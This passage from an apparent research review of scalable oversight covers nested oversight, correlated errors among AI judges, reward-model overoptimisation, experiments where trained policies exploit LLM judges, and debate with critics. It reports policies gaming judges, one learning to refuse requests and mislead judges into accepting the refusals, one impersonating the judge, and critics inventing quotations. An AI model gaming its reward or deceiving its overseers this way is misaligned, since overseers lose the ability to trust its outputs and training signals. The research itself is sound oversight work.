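With a general gap of 400 points, if the first overseer and the final model are evenly matched at the task (*D* = 0), one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the first overseer faces a middle model that is 200 general points, and therefore 200 task points, below the final one, so it wins 76% of the time. The middle model is a better overseer than the first by 200 points, so it has the same advantage over the final model and also wins 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 58% of the time.

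| Position of the first overseer | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the final model at the task | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 400 task points behind | 9% | 6% | 3% |

A third step makes each contest easier still, but adds another chance to fail. The best number of steps is therefore a compromise.

In the second row, an overseer and an overseen model of the same general ability are evenly matched. Splitting the gap then replaces one contest that the overseer will probably lose with several that it will probably lose, and it has to win them all. With two steps, it wins each contest 24% of the time and both only 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. In the first row, an overseer is 400 task points ahead of an overseen model with the same general ability. Nested oversight can use this kind of advantage, but the overseer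 must already have it.

They then applied the method to their four games, using the measured slopes and starting levels and choosing the best number of steps.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Code checking | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| War game | Overseer | 9.4% |

A debate judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. In the other games, a random overseer would almost never win. The war game has the lowest rate even though its slopes favour the overseer, because the overseer also needs a high enough starting rating. A judge that improves faster than the policy can still lose most of the time for several generations.

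All four rates are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues ran the games in early 2025, when their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. The slopes they found may not hold for the reasoning models that now do best as judges.

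They acknowledge several other limits. The games are simplified, and people often found the hidden flaws in the code obvious. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like. The experiments tested only single steps, and in a real chain, errors at one step could make the next one more or less likely to fail. A win shows only that the overseer prevailed in one contest, but nested oversight also requires that the overseen model is then reliable enough to oversee the next.

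### Mistakes that the judge would make too

Splitting the ability gap between judge and policy into smaller steps helps only if mistakes are easier to catch when two models are closer in ability. Closeness doesn't help with a mistake that every model in the chain would make. A judge from the policy's own family is especially likely to share its mistakes.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of task. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers than less capable models did when the answers came from themselves or from a model in the same family, and a slightly smaller share when the answers came from other families.

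Lu and colleagues measured a judge's value by its gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the policy's own accuracy. If a policy is right 60% of the time and 86% of the answers its judge accepts are correct, the gain is 26 points. Gains were smallest when judges graded their own answers and largest when they graded answers from other families. One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they answer. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers and DeepSeek's models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The comparison between families is not entirely fair, because for the strongest families the other families are mostly weaker, and weaker models' mistakes are easier to catch.

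To study shared mistakes directly, researchers need a measure that doesn't confuse similarity with accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

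If the two models agree on 90% of questions, the result is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Both are then wrong on 5% of questions, five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this into a measure called CAPA. It counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with their accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

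In one study, nine judges graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted averaged 0.84. Some of this is justified, because more accurate models deserve better grades and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 41% correctly and Llama answered 51% correctly.

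Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more overlap in mistakes among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so neither shows how far the trend holds for long answers.

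Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts the policy's answer only when the two match. It then accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If the policy gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and the judge shares 10 of those mistakes, the judge's false positive rate is 33%. If a later policy gets only 10 wrong but the later judge shares 6 of those mistakes, fewer wrong answers get through, but the false positive rate rises to 60%. If the developer then switches to harder questions on which the new policy gets 30 wrong, and the false positive rate stays at 60%, the judge accepts 18 wrong answers, up from the original 10.

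Both models in this example improved, but their individual mistakes declined faster than their shared ones. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes that AI progress works this way. It also cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues (2026), who found that judges are more likely to approve too much when their behaviour is closely tied to the graded model's.

### Panels of judges

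A developer might hope to catch shared mistakes by asking several judges. How much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

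GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five weaker open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.20. Models from different companies were no more independent of one another than three Gemini models were.

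This result supports Goel and colleagues' finding with current models, but some of the shared errors may be faults in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every accurate judge appears to make the same mistake. For example, if 4% of the labels are wrong and three otherwise independent judges each agree with the labels 92% of the time, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues report that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges make many more mistakes, so a few bad labels affect their correlation less. The researchers say their experiment does not identify the cause of the high correlation.

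Frontier and open-weight judges shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench 2, the most accurate majority vote still came from the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, which was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Weaker judges may therefore be worth keeping on a panel because they can correct mistakes that stronger judges share, even though they make more mistakes overall.

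*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of grader that is cheaper and faster. Switching to each vendor's higher-tier model left the errors correlated. The study did not establish whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, unstated conventions among the human raters, or disagreement between those raters.

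### Learning from a supervisor without copying its mistakes

A model may not copy all the mistakes of the supervisor it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on labels from smaller ones and found that the students could outperform their supervisors. The usual explanation is that the labels draw out knowledge the student already has. Later theory, summarised in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), links the gains to supervisor mistakes that the student cannot fit. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students began at 75.1% accuracy, their supervisors had 79.2%, and the students reached 82.5% after training. They gained most when their errors differed most from the supervisor's, so the growing overlap between models' mistakes could shrink this benefit. *The Capabilities and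 Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that training too long makes the student overfit to the supervisor's labels. In *Trust Functions* (2026), researchers filtered out labels that were probably wrong and made each trained student the next supervisor. This worked better than having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly, which gives nested oversight some support. But Goel and colleagues had trained their small supervisors on the task, so the supervisors were already more accurate than their students, unlike a judge that has fallen behind. A fixed set of labels also contains only the mistakes the supervisor made, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can search for more.

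## What happens to a judge's accuracy when a policy is trained against it?

Reinforcement learning automatically searches for wrong answers that the judge accepts. Such an answer earns the same reward as a right one, so the kinds of wrong answer that the judge tends to accept become more common. The judge's false positive rate then rises, even if the judge is frozen.

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of wrong answer 10% of the time and another kind 90% of the time, and that 95% of a policy's wrong answers are of the first kind and 5% are of the second. The judge's false positive rate is 14%. If each round of training changes how common the two kinds are in proportion to how often the judge accepts them, the second kind makes up 32% of the wrong answers after one round and 81% after two. The false positive rate rises to 36% and then to 75%. It would still be 14% on a test set that the developer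 collected before training.

Another judge might accept every kind of wrong answer 14% of the time. It would get the same result on the test set, but training could not raise its false positive rate. A judge's safety in training therefore depends on how evenly its errors are spread across the answers a policy could write, including those it almost never writes before training. Lyu and colleagues' more accurate judge had a concentrated weakness, accepting a lone brace as a solution to most problems.

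### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers first measured this effect in reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Collecting enough human verdicts to track a policy's true quality would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between 100,000 pairs of answers, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

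As training went on, the small reward model's scores kept climbing, but the true score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this second stage, in which pushing the measured reward higher lowers the true one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

true score = *d* × (α − β log *d*),

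where *d* is how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. (The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' outputs differ.)

By this formula, the true score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at *d* = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and the gain is gone at a distance of 7.4. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to a distance of 4.5 and rises to 1.79. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, while α hardly changed, so a policy could gain more from a larger reward model before its true score began to fall.

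Random errors in the scores can't explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, choosing high-scoring answers still improves true quality, though only by half as much as it raises the scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy ends up writing answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the true score at any given distance.

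*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that performance on a fixed test set can indicate how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Reward models that did equally well on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand it about equally well, regardless of their size and training data. But these reward models were all built on GPT-3 and trained on the same rater's choices, so they probably had similar weaknesses.

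### More convincing mistakes

Zhou's experiment on grade-school maths found much the same pattern in language-model judges. The policy, a Qwen3 model, wrote four answers to each question, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers the judge accepted to those the judge rejected. Zhou determined which answers were correct using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

On the 1,319 grade-school maths test questions, training raised the share of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%. The share that were correct barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%.

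The false positive rate rose at all three model sizes for which Zhou measured it. On a sample of 128 questions, it rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model (the figures given earlier), from 44% to 93% for the 8B model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. The 8B judge was the strictest of the three before training and the most lenient afterwards, so a low initial false positive rate did not prevent a large increase. When Zhou repeated the training with rewards based on the answer key, the gap between what the judge accepted and what was correct hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the policy for the judge's approval.

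Zhou then showed the 4B model's answers to judges that had not been used in its training. The last column is calculated from the false positive rates and the differences Zhou reports between the two rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
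| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, if all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

Every judge became worse at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Llama also began to reject more of the right answers, although it looks the most robust in the middle column. The mistakes the judge accepted after training had clean working with an arithmetic error, and they were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a check on length or formatting would not catch them.

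Requiring all three judges to accept an answer helped little, and training against the panel was worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The earlier advice to keep some weaker judges on a panel came from tests on fixed answers, but training against a panel rewards the policy for wrong answers that all the judges accept.

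The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it is small when the policy is usually right. When Zhou let the 4B model reason before answering, it got 84% of a set of questions right, and the gap after training was only nine points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Developers usually train on questions that a policy often gets wrong, where the gap can be much larger.

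A policy doesn't always find the judge's weakness during training. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the false positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the judge's acceptance rate did not rise. These runs were short, and longer training would give the policy more chances to find the weakness.

Selection can also exploit the weakness without any training. Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used the model's own verdicts to pick one. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the share of programs the model accepted and the share that passed the tests from 20 to 59 points. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

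### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to work out the solution for itself and to reject an answer when unsure. Zhou suspected that seeing the policy's answer was swaying the judge. The judge was therefore required to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time.

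A variant in which the judge never sees the policy's answer did equally well, accepting about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. When Zhou used this judge as the reward in a new round of self-play, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of these questions it gets wrong, which Zhou reports as 7%.

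That 7% is also the main reason for caution. The judge solved about 93% of the questions on its own, while the policy, which was the same model with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 21%. In effect, a strong judge was grading a much weaker policy, the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle.

Suppose instead that a policy can solve a question and its judge can't. The judge writes down a wrong answer, compares it with the policy's correct answer, and rejects the policy's. Only answers that repeat the judge's mistake can then earn a reward. Having the judge answer first would be harmful on such questions, especially if, as Goel and colleagues found, capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

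Zhou's coding test gives some evidence of this. When the judges wrote their own solutions first, the gap after choosing among 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge. It rose from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a short final answer to compare. Zhou leaves open-ended work, where a judge might instead commit to a rubric or set of tests, for future research.

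### Judges that reason about open-ended answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the open-ended case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a model's scores as the truth. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the large model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

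Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge. The large model's scores for the same policies fell regardless of the judge's size, but with larger judges they peaked higher and started falling later. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with larger reward models.

When the policy was trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the large model's scores for it rose throughout training. The judges' agreement with the large model on a fixed test set did little to predict this difference. The table shows that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

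| Judge | Agreement with the large model | Did the trained policies score highly with the large model? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with the large model's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, but not trained on the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest didn't appear to. A developer who chose a judge by its test score could easily have picked a bad one.

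The reasoning judges appeared to succeed because policies learned to deceive them. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse requests and then mislead the judge into treating the refusals as correct. The same outputs deceived the large model, even though it had not supplied any of the policy's rewards. Its score for such policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies found the strategy at that point. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to target the pattern, without success.

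The weakness was not specific to that model. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time in creative writing. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, both far more capable models. Policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well there, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the starting model.

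A study that treats one model's judgments as the truth can therefore mistake successful deception for real progress. In this case, people noticed the deception only because they read the outputs. The same reservation applies to Gao and colleagues' curves, though they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

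### The capability gap or the judge's own strength?

These experiments conflict with what Wang calls the gap account, the natural assumption that whether a judge fails depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Engels and colleagues' model makes successful oversight depend on this gap, and Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2026 that judge hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. The alternative, the judge account, is that the judge's own strength determines how fast and how far a policy can exploit it. Under the gap account, a developer needs to keep the judge stronger than the policy, whereas under the judge account a weak judge is dangerous even when the policy is weaker still.

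A study that tests a weak judge and a strong one against the same policy can't show whether hacking depends on the judge's own strength or on the gap between judge and policy, because changing the judge changes both. For instance, Kenton and colleagues' baseline, in which the policy hacked a weaker frozen judge faster, fits either explanation.

Three results favour the judge account. First, Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both policies, and the gap between the measured and true scores was about the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Wang says that Gao and colleagues noted conflicting internal findings, but their note is about how much data a reward model needs. Two policy sizes are too few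 to rule out a sudden change at larger ones.

Wang describes the second result, which comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, an unaccepted ICLR 2026 submission by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov. They varied both the policy and the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. The judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a policy with 8 billion parameters deceived a much more capable judge with 120 billion.

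### Wang's crossed design

To separate the accounts, Wang trained two small policies against several judges on grade-school maths, so that some combinations had similar gaps but different judges. Each of the 12 combinations of judge and policy had two to four training runs. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

For each combination, Wang set a pass mark at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training. Hacking depth is the rise in the judge's false positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible. If the rate goes from 26.5% to 86%, the depth is (86 − 26.5) / (100 − 26.5), or about 0.81. Wang averaged the depth over steps 101 to 150 of training, and measured the pace of hacking by how many steps the depth took to reach 0.5.

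The gap between judge and policy is measured here as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For a 3B judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that solves 33% of the problems, the gap is ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67) = 2.40 in the judge's favour.

Before running any experiment with the 3B judge, Wang chose two pairs of combinations to compare. All the judges in the table are from the Qwen2.5 family.

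| Pair | Judge and policy | Judge's lead | Steps to reach a depth of 0.5 | Average depth, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.5B judge, 0.5B policy | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the stronger judge had the smaller lead, yet its accuracy fell later and less than the other judge's. If the size of the lead determined how soon accuracy fell, the accuracy of the judge with the larger lead should have held at least as long. Wang chose the timing comparison beforehand but added the comparison of how far accuracy fell only after seeing the results.

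Each pair also changes the policy, and the 0.5B policy starts with many more wrong answers, which could explain part of the difference. But when Wang changed only the policy, the larger policy did not consistently exploit the judge faster. It took about as long as the smaller policy against the 1.5B judge (21 steps versus 19) and longer against the 3B judge (37 versus 26). Against the 7B judge, it reached a depth of 0.5 much sooner, but the two policies reached 0.3 at about the same time.

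Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be less deeply fooled. The rank correlation between a judge's AUC before training and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judge's lead over the policy was more weakly correlated with depth, at −0.30, and the 95% interval (−0.80 to 0.34) includes zero.

Even so, Wang says that 12 combinations can't settle the dispute. The lead is the judge's AUC on a log-odds scale minus a constant for each policy, so AUC and lead rank the judges in the same order for any one policy and can differ only in comparisons between the two policies. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero (−0.95 to 0.00). Because the 12 combinations share judges and policies, they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would, and the true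 intervals are wider. For pace, neither AUC nor the lead had a correlation that could be distinguished from zero.

The experiment also barely tests the gap account's main case, a judge weaker than its policy. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved the maths problems about as well (58.5% against 61%). The policy fooled it almost completely, reaching a depth of 0.98, but depth had already reached 0.97 with Wang's larger comparison judge, so a wider gap had little room to make things worse.

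### Whether the policy learned anything

The accuracy of Wang's policies never detectably rose, so it did not follow the rise and then fall that Gao and colleagues found. Across the 12 combinations, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose more than four points above its starting level. Against weak judges it collapsed, in one case from 33% to 2%. The judge's acceptance rate rose in every combination where Wang recorded it.

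A policy could also fail to improve because the training recipe is too short or too weak. Wang tested this by repeating the training with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains why its accuracy had stayed flat. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show whether the judge prevented it from learning.

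Accuracy looked better on the answers that the policies wrote during training, rising in 11 of the 12 combinations by up to 24 points. Wang checked four of these combinations after 50 training steps and found that the policies were mostly giving their most common answer more consistently, while the accuracy of that answer hardly changed. The same thing happened when the answer key supplied the reward. A developer who tracked accuracy only on training samples would have mistaken this greater consistency for learning.

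### How far the judge account reaches

A judge's size is a poor guide to its strength. Against the same 0.5B policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 (Qwen2.5), 0.67 (Llama 3.1) and 0.85 (OLMo 2). Wang also screened eight measurements that might predict depth better than AUC and committed to the best one before testing it on three new judges. That measurement put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, and AUC put all three. But random guessing would rank three judges perfectly one time in six, so neither result is strong evidence. Wang limits the finding about AUC to judges without special training, because other researchers found that more accurate trained verifiers could still be hacked.

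The study is also small, testing policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters and judges of at most 8 billion on one kind of problem. All the judges gave single-word verdicts, although Zhou's results suggest that a judge is much harder to exploit if it first works out an answer. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper. Wang designed each stage, fixed the plan before each set of runs, and says he checked all the figures. He and an agent read 300 accepted answers that had been automatically marked wrong and found that 5.7% were correct.

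The two accounts are partly compatible. Wang calculated each judge's AUC on the answers of the policy it was about to grade, and the AUC was lower for the better policy. If a lower AUC leads to deeper hacking, then a better policy makes hacking worse by lowering the AUC, as the gap account predicts. The remaining dispute is whether the gap also worsens hacking in other ways.

To find out, researchers would need a policy that solves many problems its judge can't, and judges of different strengths that start with the same AUC on that policy's answers. The ground truth would have to come from an answer key rather than a stronger model, because a policy like Liu and colleagues' could appear to succeed by deceiving both the judge and the stronger model.

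## Can a critic as capable as the policy make up for a weaker judge?

Wang's experiments suggest that the stronger a judge is, the less a policy can exploit it, but a developer overseeing a frontier model may have no stronger judge to use. In debate, another model helps the judge by arguing against the policy's answer before the judge decides. If that critic is a copy of the policy, it improves whenever the policy does, so a judge that stays the same might still keep up.

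### Why an argument might be easier to judge than an answer

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). In its simplest form, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both models learn by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did with Go.

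Counting prime numbers is one example of how a critic can help a weaker judge. Suppose a policy claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. A judge that can only add and test single numbers has no quick way to check this, so the policy must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the critic points to it. The policy then splits that half in two, the critic points to the wrong quarter, and after about 20 rounds they disagree over a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime and learns which of them was wrong. If the policy had given the right total, the critic would have had no false figure to point to.

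Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge alone can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real models don't debate perfectly. The critic in the example has to know which half is wrong, and the question has to break into pieces that the judge can check. The proposal also assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

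In their own small experiment, two programs argued about a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Early tests with hidden text

In the first successful debate experiments with language models, the judge also lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued over multiple-choice questions about a long text that only they could read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues its case unopposed, and they became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. In consultancy, they became less accurate as the consultant became more skilled. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher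 Julian Michael attributed this partly to a gullible judge, which believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and models trained to debate, and still found that judges became more accurate with more skilled debaters.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend an answer chosen at random. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the source text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

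These results gave weak support for using debate in training, where the judge normally sees the whole question. In the experiments that hid the text from the judge, much of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge needed. The 2024 work also mostly measured the judge's verdicts, but a developer wants to know what a policy learns from them.

### Training a policy with a critic

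In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues made the critic part of training. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about two-thirds of the maths problems on its own. The problems resembled those of the AIME contest and had known answers, which the researchers used to measure the results but not for training.

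In the baseline, the policy reasons privately and writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The policy's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the policy model also acts as the critic, which reads the solution and writes a short criticism before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique earns 0.25. In another run, the researchers rewarded the policy for matching the true answers, which shows roughly how well it could do with a perfect grader.

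| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The weak judge lowered the policy's score from 77.30 to 72.63, a loss of 4.67 points. Adding the critic raised the score to 74.74, which recovered 2.11 points, or about 45% of the loss.

That percentage is uncertain because the gap is small and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If the true-answer figure were at the bottom of its 95% interval (75.85%), the critic would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

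The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. The researchers could find the baseline's peak only because they had those answers. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily after the peak, and the policy's accuracy fell with it even as its reward rose. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

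The comparison may exaggerate how much longer the judge lasts. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. They also used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses, even if the critic contributes nothing. But Gao and colleagues found that a policy's true score depends on how far it has moved from its starting point, which suggests that slower training alone would delay the peak without raising it. The higher peak is therefore better evidence of the critic's help than the delay is.

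The baseline policy learned a crude trick: inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

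The critic also changed during training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so at first, but it had almost stopped by the end because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the answer. Some of its objections identified steps that the policy had skipped, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

### Weaker judges and longer critiques

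A judge that can't solve the problems has to rely more on the debate. Kenton and colleagues created one by switching off Flash Lite's private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the policy write a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal didn't help with the normal judge.

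In the transcripts, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the policy had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold or capitals. The policy learned to reply in the same style. Judging still improved once the policy could rebut the critic, perhaps because it could expose the critic's false claims, but neither side had learned to argue honestly.

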